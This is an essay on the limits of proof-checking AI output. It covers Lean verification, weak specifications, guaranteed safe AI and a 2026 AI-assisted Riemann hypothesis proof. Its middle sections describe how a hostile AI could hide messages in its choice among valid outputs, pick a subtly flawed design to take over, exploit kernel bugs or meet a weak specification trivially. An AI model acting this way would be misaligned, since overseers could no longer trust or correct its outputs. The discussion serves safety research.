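# Research judgment, problem selection and strategic advice: what proof-checking of AI output cannot certify

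## What does a proof checker certify, and what must people supply?

A proof checker is a computer program that reads a mathematical statement and a proposed proof, both written in an exact formal language, and tests whether each step follows by fixed rules. Mathematicians use such programs to check proofs of difficult theorems, and engineers have used them to establish that the core of an operating system does what its designers intended. Some AI safety researchers want to use them to check the answers of future AI systems, which may be too capable and too opaque for people to trust directly. If a system must attach a proof to every answer, and a simple program checks the proof, people can use the answer without first understanding how the system works internally.

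In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue for requiring AI systems to prove that their recommended actions are safe. People could check the proofs whatever the goals of the systems that wrote them. The usual objection is that this requirement would exclude some of the most valuable work a capable AI could do, such as choosing what to study, interpreting ambiguous evidence and advising a government, because none of these tasks comes with an exact statement to prove. The strength of this objection depends on what a proof checker establishes and what people must supply.

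### How the checking works

Most of the formal proofs that AI systems wrote in 2025 and 2026 are in Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs) with a large shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. First, a person or an AI rewrites a claim as a formal statement. A prover, again human or machine, then searches for a proof and writes it as one long expression. Lean treats every statement as a "type" and every proof as an expression of that type, so it checks a proof by checking that the expression has the right type.

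Lean's trusted core, called the kernel, checks whether an expression proves a given statement. According to the handbook *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel contains only the minimum needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. It checks the expression piece by piece, using definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (statements that Lean's users agree to take without proof), and accepts or rejects the whole. For "2 + 3 = 5", it expands the definition of addition, gets the same number on both sides and accepts the proof. It should reject any expression offered as a proof of "2 + 3 = 6".

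The prover doesn't have to be trustworthy, because searching for a proof and checking it are separate tasks. A course text, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, describes the design as "untrusted proof search over a tiny trusted base". The search can use guesswork or a neural network, and can fail a million times, since only the final expression reaches the kernel. Checking also takes far less computation than searching. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for another proof system, Metamath, that has 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

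People must still trust the checker and the setup in which it runs. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to deceive, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. For those it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the intended theorem in a separate file. Comparator then builds the AI's proof inside a sandbox (an isolated environment), replays it through Lean's kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the proved theorem matches the one in the file. The manual says this check still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that comparator and the sandbox work, and that the person wrote the right theorem in the file.

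The assumption about the kernel failed in 2026. A July release note from Lean (2026) describes a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. Comparator did not stop the attack. An independent checker, nanoda, lacked this bug but had another. The bug's discoverer, Ramana Kumar, showed that a single proof could exploit both. Developers have repaired both programs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports a further soundness bug, found during an effort to prove parts of the kernel correct. Such faults are a serious concern for anyone who accepts proofs from a hostile AI, but they occur in small programs, and programmers know how to address them by repairing the code, writing a second checker independently, and comparing the results.

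### A sorting program that returns nothing

It is harder to check that the theorem in the file captures what people want. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and the specification (the exact formal statement of what an output must satisfy) is "the output list is in order". A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items out of order. The AI can prove this in a line or two, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof.

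*Week 9*, a chapter of lecture notes on Lean, gives the standard fix, which is to require that the output also be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same items the same number of times. This second condition is not enough alone either, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. The full specification is that, for every list *xs*, the list *sort(xs)* is in order and is a permutation of *xs*. The notes include a complete proof that insertion sort, which takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted, meets both conditions.

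Verification means showing that an output meets a specification, and validation means judging whether the specification captures what people meant. The kernel does the verifying, and it would accept the useless program under the weak specification just as it would accept insertion sort under the full one. Only a person who wanted sorted lists could notice the difference. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that, for software, "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

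Mistakes in validation are common even in elementary subjects. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and had language models write programs with proofs that the programs met them. The researchers inspected a random sample of the successes by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. The models sometimes gave trivial solutions that satisfied the weak specifications.

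The same problem occurs in mathematics. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a mechanical proof of the defect. Many variants overlap, so these figures are not error rates. Some statements had lost a hypothesis in translation from English to Lean. Others were wrong because of Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers and 2 / 0 equals 0, so a formula can look right but mean something else.

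Software can do part of the validation. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tries the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict one another and therefore imply anything. The check was prompted by a statement about the zeros of certain functions that had passed as faithful when translated back into English, although its hypotheses could never all be true together. But *ProofVMM* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether a formalization preserves the meaning of the original, so no such tool will catch every error.

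A field test from April 2026 gives a fair picture of what verification guarantees. Ten AI agents had written a file-compression program in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent tried to break the program in more than 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a crash in the part that reads archive headers, for which nobody had proved anything, and a memory bug in the runtime system that every Lean program depends on. Taken alone, the round-trip theorem also doesn't guarantee compression, since a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it.

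*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) audits the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about prime numbers. It treats three questions separately: whether the formal statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software is sound, and whether the formal statement accurately expresses the conjecture.

### From programs to actions in the world

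Unlike a sorted list, most of what people want from AI has effects outside mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an architecture with three components for such cases. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier, which doesn't need access to the AI's internal workings, then proves that the AI's output satisfies the specification according to the model, or at least gives a sound bound on the probability that it doesn't.

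*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model of the world can be vague and still be right. It is answering critics who object that every model is wrong somewhere, so a proof about the model guarantees nothing about the world. For example, a model might say only that a temperature is below 50 degrees. If that is true and the equipment is safe at every temperature below 50, the proof of safety applies to the real equipment. Human behaviour can be handled similarly, with a model that allows a set of possible behaviours and a verifier that must establish safety for each. Such conservative models also forbid some harmless things. The paper describes a test that would pass a virus only if none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and concedes that the test would rule out some helpful gene therapies.

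Some error in the model remains anyway, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for it in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001, that lower bound is about 37%. Such guarantees are therefore strongest over short horizons or in well-understood machinery.

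A proof of safety also leaves the AI free to choose among the safe outputs, and a hostile system could use that choice to hide a message. If 1,024 plans meet the specification, the AI's selection can carry ten bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024). *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes closing this channel by also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give the one correct answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where requiring uniqueness is too strict, a weaker rule would cap the information that the choice can carry.

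A list of numbers has exactly one sorted version, so an AI that returns sorted lists can't encode a message in its choice of output. It could encode one in a sorting program, because insertion sort, many other sorting algorithms, and versions of each with renamed variables all meet the same specification. Research plans and strategic advice also leave room for messages, since nobody expects them to have a unique right answer.

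### Which outputs have a specification?

Outputs fall into three kinds, according to how much of what people want from them can be formally specified. Calculations and theorems are *fully specified*, as is a sorting program if its users want only sorted lists. People still have to validate the specification, but it is usually short, many people can review it, and a good one can be reused for any number of outputs.

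For other outputs, people can specify only a *proxy*, something that usually goes along with what they want. Most commercial software is like this. Its makers can write tests and prove particular properties, but the customer wants a useful program. Proxies are risky because a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues take harmful chatbot advice as their example of something hard to specify. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, people disagree about borderline cases of "harm", and a rule against advice that the AI itself "believes" to be harmful would require a way to read its beliefs. An easier substitute may track harm well in ordinary use but stop tracking it when a strong optimizer targets the substitute.

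The remaining outputs have *no specification*, because the people who want them could not write down even a rough condition that separates good ones from bad. Most research plans are like this. A plan is good if the work proves fruitful, and nobody can state in advance what will count as fruitful in terms a checker could test. With policy advice, people disagree about goals as well as about how the world works.

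A proof checker could handle only part of a data analysis. Once an analyst has fixed the data, the statistical model and the estimand (the exact quantity to estimate), the arithmetic is fully specified. But there is no specification for deciding whether that quantity answers the question somebody asked. Plans and policy papers also contain sums and deductions that a checker could check.

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI accept much of this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but calls it unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. It also argues that a safety specification need not capture everything people value, only the states that a system must never enter. That is a good answer for a power grid, where most of the task is staying within limits, but it helps much less with advice. A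 provably harmless research plan may still waste ten years, and people consult an adviser to choose well among options that are already permissible.

### Gödel's limit is a different one

This difficulty is easily confused with a more famous one, but the two are different. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) extends the argument to AI. The paper calls a system *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain, and *trusted* if people assume it is safe. A system counts as *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. The paper proves that no system can have all three properties.

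The simplest version of the proof concerns an AI system, A, that judges whether computer programs always halt. A program G runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G halts, G loops forever; if A gives any other answer, G halts at once. An answer that G halts would therefore be false, so a safe A never gives it, and G halts. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can thus prove in a few lines that G halts, but A can never report this.

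The definitions are strict, since a single contrived program is enough to disqualify a system from being AGI, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the result may not hold under looser definitions of safety and trust. Their result differs from the objection about judgment because "G halts" is perfectly specified, and A lacks a way to reach the answer. An outsider who takes A's safety as an extra assumption can supply the missing proof. With a research plan, adding axioms or using a stronger prover doesn't help until someone states what to prove. Panigrahy and Sharan list specifying safety objectives as a challenge beyond those that their theorem identifies.

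## Could an AI that outputs only proofs change the world's course?

Even if nobody can specify a good research plan, proof checking could still make powerful AI safe and useful if proofs alone could achieve something important enough. Arbital's short dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* argues that they could not. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, and much of its material on AI came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety. In the dialogue, Alice keeps adding restrictions to an imagined AI, and Bob keeps looking for ways it could still do harm.

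### From question-answerer to proof machine

Alice first suggests an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that somebody has to build this restriction into the AI's goals, and nobody knows how to formalize "do nothing except answer questions". He also thinks the restriction limits the AI too much. Other groups may build superintelligent AI, so he wants the first safe system to protect people from later, dangerous ones. An AI that could act in the world might do this, while one that only answers questions could do it by explaining how to build an AI that acts, but then its answers would be just as dangerous. Bob says the restriction isn't worth the lost ability if it makes the AI only 0.01% safer.

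Alice then seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob points out that the currents in the AI's transistors affect the radio waves leaving the chamber, so the AI might learn to send signals. Alice puts it inside three nested simulations and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it could manipulate the person reading its answers. Alice won't tell it that people exist, but Bob suspects it could work out a great deal from its own code. She cuts its answers to a few bits, and when Bob objects that the timing of an answer also carries information, she controls the timing too.

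Bob now asks what anyone could do with a few bits. Alice would ask the AI which of two policies offers the better way out of the danger from AI. Bob wouldn't trust the answer, because an AI with bad goals could pick the policy that helps some future hostile AI, and he thinks the two AIs could coordinate without communicating.

Alice's last design doesn't require trusting the AI's answer. People choose theorems in advance and write them in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. The AI sends its proofs to a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless. When Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable from those axioms (AI has since proved it), Bob asks how that would save the world. He grants that some fields of mathematics would advance a great deal, but he thinks his own field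 at MIRI would gain weeks at most, because "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them".

So Alice lets the AI suggest theorems. Bob objects that the AI could outline a design for future AI systems and prove something about it, but choose a design with a hidden flaw that lets the AI take over.

### The trade-off in six steps

Bob's case can be written as an argument:

1. A powerful AI may have goals that its users didn't intend and can't detect.
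2. Such an AI is safe to use only if its output gives it almost no influence over what people do next.
3. Only a verdict on a theorem that people chose in advance meets this condition.
4. To protect the world from other AIs with such verdicts, people would need a theorem whose proof would make the difference.
5. People have no such theorem, and finding one is harder than proving it.
6. So an AI that is restricted enough to be safe can't protect the world from other AIs.

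Bob won't let the AI propose theorems because of Premise 3. The AI could convey a message through its choice of true theorems, just as it could through its choice of safe plans, without proving anything false. It could prove that a design has one attractive property and leave out the property that makes the design dangerous.

Some people who like theorems support Premise 5. A commenter on *Why theorems a brief defence*, who hopes to use mathematical results to design safer training methods, thinks that formulating the right theorem is probably harder than proving it. The commenter would happily switch on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true, even though nobody has proved it. On this view, most of the value lies in connecting safety to a precise statement, even an unproved one.

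Yudkowsky's doubts also centre on premise 5. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* collects his remarks on "pivotal acts", actions that would decisively reduce the danger from later AI. He imagines aliens who promise humanity a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He says a fairly shallow system that memorized proof patterns and searched widely might then be enough, and building one would become the obvious line of research. He thinks a pure theorem prover would probably be much easier to make safe than a general AI, but he knows of no theorem whose proof would bring a comparable benefit in the real world.

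Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. Commenters on the Arbital page compare the oracle to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. One commenter notes that people can recover a whole solution from yes-or-no answers. They can ask whether any solution starts with 1, then, if so, whether any starts with 11, and so on. About 1,000 answers are enough to recover a chip layout that takes 1,000 bits to describe.

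This procedure also limits the AI's influence. If people always keep a 1 where a solution allows it, their rule leads to a single layout, and an AI that must prove each answer can't steer them to another. It can still refuse to answer, which the commenter recognizes as a problem. But if people stop for good at the first refusal, the AI can only choose where they stop. That gives it 1,001 possible outcomes, or about ten bits of influence, and less if people discard unfinished layouts.

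People can therefore get designs as well as verdicts from an untrusted AI when they can state exactly what the design must do. A gap in their specification might still let through a bad design by accident, but the AI couldn't pick the worst one on purpose. This doesn't help with premise 5, because people must still write the specification.

### Twenty uses for a proof oracle

One way to attack premise 5 is to look for useful theorems. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* offers twenty uses, chosen to refute the claim that mathematical provers would be no help with AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Grouped by what people would have to supply before a prover could start, they are:

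| Proposed uses | What people must supply |
|---|---|
| Prove the Collatz conjecture; produce encryption that quantum computers can't break; earn $6 million and donate it to alignment (presumably from mathematics prizes) | Little, since mathematicians can already state such problems |
| Design an AI chip; find the trading algorithm with the best returns on past prices; emulate a person from recordings of their actions; build an image generator that never reproduces its training images; find the shortest program that outputs the list, and ask it for a twenty-first item | Data and an exact measure of success |
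| Settle whether the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics is true, whether the universe is deterministic, whether free will exists and whether God exists; test the Chinchilla scaling laws, which say how to divide computing power between model size and data | A complete theory of physics or, for the scaling laws, a mathematical account of language and training |
| Solve alignment; solve a simpler version about an AI that makes diamonds; write programs whose effects are limited in space and time; build a "helpful, harmless and honest" chatbot; test whether different minds form the same natural concepts; work out what a person would conclude after a million years of thinking about alignment; find the social structure that best keeps people in large organizations working towards shared aims | Definitions or models that nobody has written down |

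The oracle in this list is far more capable than Alice's. It accepts problems in ordinary mathematical English, turns them into formal specifications, and writes readable summaries of its proofs. A commenter objects that a theorem prover normally starts from a statement someone has already formalized. Another says that people have spent years trying to formalize the diamond problem. The list's author replies that only two or three of the twenty items are practical with systems likely to exist before superhuman AI, though most might be possible with a superintelligent prover in a box.

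Even some uses that are easy to state would disappoint. An oracle could prove that a trading algorithm earns the highest possible return on the last thirty years of prices. But that algorithm would probably have, in effect, memorized those prices, so the proof would be no evidence that it could make money in the future.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes a more ambitious plan: use a theorem prover to earn more than $100 billion, then spend the money on a private or multinational intelligence agency that watches for dangerous AI research. The post puts the CIA's budget at about $15 billion a year, so a fortune that large could pay for a similar agency for several years. The prover would also attack common encryption and look for security holes, and the agency would build support for an international ban. A commenter replies that these are two plans, one for making money and one for saving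 the world with it, and the author agrees. Proofs contribute mostly to the first. The ban depends on persuading governments, and the author admits having thought much less about that part.

### Verified infrastructure and treaties

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that many modest proofs, rather than one decisive theorem, could make powerful AI less dangerous. She has in mind systems that might manipulate people or copy themselves onto other computers but can't discover and exploit new physics by thought alone. People would keep such systems contained and use them to write verified software and design verified hardware for water supplies, transport and other essential services. AI tools that only find bugs help attackers as much as defenders, but software proven to have no exploitable bugs favours defenders.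 Ammann's approach would make the world harder for AIs to damage, whereas Bob wanted an AI that could stop other AIs.

She also expects proofs to help rivals cooperate. Suppose two governments agree to limit the computing power used to train any one AI system. Each could give the other a proof that its data centre had stayed below the limit, perhaps a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing anything else. Safety tests could provide similar reassurance, but probably only if each side showed the other its secrets. This reply to Bob comes closer than any other to a theorem that changes history. The claim "This cluster performed fewer than X operations" is easy to state, and a proof of it could make an agreement possible, though people would still have to choose X and want the agreement.

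Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for some work, including chatbots and problems that depend on individual human behaviour, which is hard to model unless it averages out over large numbers of people. Negotiating the treaty would involve open-ended conversation and individual behaviour, so the AI's proofs would be little help in reaching an agreement, though they could help to enforce it.

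The software engineer Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that the proofs would reassure a rival. The rival would need to know that the actual machine matches the one described in the proof and has no hidden components. Dickson expects this to require intensive and continuous physical inspection. Ammann would attach the proof to the machine cryptographically, but she agrees that people would also need to trust the hardware. The rivals would then have to inspect chips, which is easier than trusting each other about everything, but still difficult.

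Dickson also thinks proofs about software remove less risk than people suppose. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software and programming account for about 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

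Dickson's DNA example is less convincing. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating entire human bodies, each with some 36 trillion cells. A commenter calls this a straw man because the proposals address narrower questions, such as whether a machine can be made to synthesize certain known pathogens.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, objects to replacing general AI with verified tools. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-specified software at many tasks, so companies will continue to use it and somebody will have to manage the remaining risk. Tools also turn into agents easily, because a user can repeatedly ask a tool for the best next action and carry out each answer automatically. This would be hard to do with Alice's oracle, which returns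 only a 0 or a 1, but not with a tool that answers open questions.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about the dangers of general AI when arguing that they are necessary. This is close to Bob's dilemma, and chatbots and other I-know-it-when-I-see-it cases are outside the domains where guarantees are feasible. Hatfield-Dodds also called the programme "vaporware". That charge now looks wrong for software, because AI systems routinely write verified programs. It is stronger against guarantees about the physical world, which also need a sound model of that world.

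### "Any problem that humans want solved"

Another commenter on Ammann's post asked "what fraction of economically valuable work" would be covered if people could use powerful AI only where they can formally verify its answers. Nobody in the discussion gave an estimate, but Steve Omohundro, answering Hatfield-Dodds in the same thread, implied that all of it would be. He wrote that "any problem that humans want solved" can be solved "just as well" by an AI that accepts only formal specifications and returns solutions with proofs.

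A comment in *The Friendly AI Game* argues that a theorem prover with no information about the world can't translate a book from English into Finnish so that a native speaker considers it a good translation. Omohundro could reply that people should put the information into the specification. They might require the translation to share many phrases with existing human translations, but a clumsy text can do that, and a new book has no translations to compare. Or they might train a neural network to predict Finnish readers' ratings and ask for a text that scores at least 9 out of 10. That is a formal specification, and a checker can confirm the score by running the network. But a powerful optimizer could meet it with a text that exploits the network's mistakes and that no Finnish reader would enjoy.

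Omohundro's claim is therefore true in a weak sense, because people can always write down some formal problem related to what they want. But for "just as well" to hold, a solution to the formal problem must also be a good solution to the original one, and only readers of the translation can establish that.

Omohundro proposes that a biosafety board approve a list of safe DNA sequences, and that a gatekeeper prevent the synthesis machine from making anything else. Whether a sequence is on the list can be specified perfectly, and the gatekeeper could provide real protection against an AI trying to make a pathogen. But the scientific problem is deciding which sequences belong on the list, and Omohundro leaves that judgment to the board.

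Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, suggests getting more of this knowledge out of the AI itself. Developers would let neural networks learn, have them rewrite what they have learned as verified code, and deploy only the code. In tests, models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and for 27% in Lean. Tegmark conjectures that smarter systems can put a larger share of their knowledge into code, noting that cats can't write programs and people can turn a modest part of what they know into programs. This may well be right, but the success rates don't test it, since they measure how often a model meets a specification it has been given. A network that had learned to translate into Finnish might write out its method as a program, with a proof that the program never crashes or leaks the manuscript, but Finnish readers would still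 have to judge the translation.

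## What did the checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis settle?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper explaining the proof. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to release it.

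This is close to the provability oracle that Bob called useless, except that mathematicians kept the proof and could study it.

### Zeros on a line

For a number *s* greater than 1, the zeta function ζ(*s*) is the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Leonhard Euler discovered that multiplying the factors 1/(1 − *p*⁻ˢ) for every prime *p* gives the same value, because every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. The function therefore carries information about the primes.

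In 1859 Bernhard Riemann applied the function to complex numbers, which are points on a plane whose "real" part gives the distance across and whose "imaginary" part gives the distance up. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that the function can be smoothly extended in exactly one way from the region where the sum works to every point except *s* = 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that these other zeros all have real part 1/2, and so lie on a single vertical line.

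The position of the zeros determines how far the count of primes can differ from the standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for primes up to *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. Alpöge's archive also contains a proof of the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37.

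### Four tests, one of them for people

The day after the release, the organizations behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests for AI-written Lean code that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

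The first test is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Mathlib defines it in one line: for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. To check this, a reader has to know that Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so −2(*n* + 1) takes the intended values −2, −4, −6 and so on. The reader also has to know that Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even at *s* = 1, where the usual zeta function is undefined.

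Buzzard's post shows how easily such a line can go wrong. It gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and any *n* of 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so this is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. Lean still accepts the definition because it is well-formed, even though it doesn't state Fermat's Last Theorem.

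Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements in Alpöge's archive clause by clause. The statement about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, but those about Dirichlet L-functions came with the release, so they had not received the same scrutiny. They concern zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, so writing "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0" would have made two of the statements false.

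For the main theorem, the Lean and Mathlib communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had "carefully vetted" the definition. Software could help a little, but a person still has to read the statement being proved. Maier reports that volunteers combined the proof with an earlier formalization to derive Robin's inequality, a claim about the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Robin's inequality needs only divisors, logarithms and a constant, so somebody who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can read that statement instead.

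The other three tests were for machines:

- *Does the code compile?* Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without errors, as he reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), and dozens of other people compiled them too.
- *Does it prove the intended statement?* Comparator and a second program both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement. Sutherland also found that the archive's copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, byte for byte, so nobody had quietly redefined the zeta function. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.
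- *Is the proof valid?* Lean's kernel accepted every file. So did lean4lean, an independent checker. Another, nanoda, accepted the whole exported proof in 28 minutes, and a third, con-leche, took just over three.

The last test matters most if an AI might try to exploit a bug in the checker. Con-leche was written in response to several such bugs that people had found over the summer. It comes with a proof that, if standard set theory is consistent, its checking algorithm can't accept a proof of a false statement. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and that proof, under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. Claude also wrote the code under test, which could make the check circular, but Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and nanoda and lean4lean don't depend on con-leche. De Moura adds that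 a bug in the compiler could still undermine con-leche, which is why Breitner also made a version in another programming language. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but he also published the logs, the exported proof and the commands, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo with the same result. It would be a remarkable coincidence if faults in all these programs made them wrong about the same proof.

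The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy for people to check, because it is short and rests on definitions that many others use. Buzzard in effect contrasts it with a recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. A machine can check 17 million lines of proof in minutes, but people have more to check as the statement and its definitions get longer.

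### What nobody could explain

In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the result, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians did know something about the strategy. Alpöge's note describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials that have the same zero many times over. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, and Claude's decisive suggestion was to imitate one with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry a function with one kind of symmetry to a function with another. But this outline falls well short of an explanation, and Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

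*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge thinks the main lesson is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. As McBurnett quotes him, "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, the proof's length is mostly a sign of missing definitions, and someone who finds them will be able to give a much shorter proof.

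In March the mathematician Terence Tao explained that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). When Alpöge released his proof, Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were and put the Riemann hypothesis last (Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The other two came with papers that people could read, at least in rough form.

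### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

Some critics think the achievement amounts to very little without an explanation. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible, something mathematicians can share, and a source of insight. They reason that a proof justifies belief by letting people who follow it see for themselves that the theorem is true. Nobody could grasp Alpöge's 17 million lines, so people who believed the theorem on that basis were trusting software and the people who ran it.

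De Toffoli and Duede know that mathematicians also trust each other. Hardly any of them check every result they use from another field, but they could in principle check an ordinary proof. A commenter on another mathematician's blog raises the harder case of the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians accept its original human proof, although no one person understands all of it. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that experts understood the parts and together covered the whole proof. On 20 November, nobody could have assembled a group of experts who together understood Alpöge's proof.

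Their argument is a good account of what was missing, but a weaker reason to deny that Alpöge had a proof. Anyone can run nanoda, and its verdict depends on fixed rules rather than anybody's reputation. Relying on it still takes trust, but a much narrower kind than trusting an author. Their definition also oddly implies that the same code, unchanged, could become a proof months later, once enough people had understood it.

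The number theorist Brian Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Conrad had taught Alessandro Masullo, who had written a rival draft proof, so he was not a neutral observer. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the blogger Persiflage (2026) asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. Persiflage tells students that understanding is the goal of mathematics, but thinks Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Now a proof can exist without that understanding, and "the work on RH can begin".

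Chu (2026), in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*, thinks that merely knowing the theorem is true changes little in the meantime. The day before the release, many people were fairly sure that the hypothesis was true but didn't know how to prove it, and in Chu's view they were in the same position the day after. Chu also maintains that Lean certificates can't be trusted without extensive peer review. That caution was reasonable on the day of the release, but checks over the following days resolved the concern about correctness.

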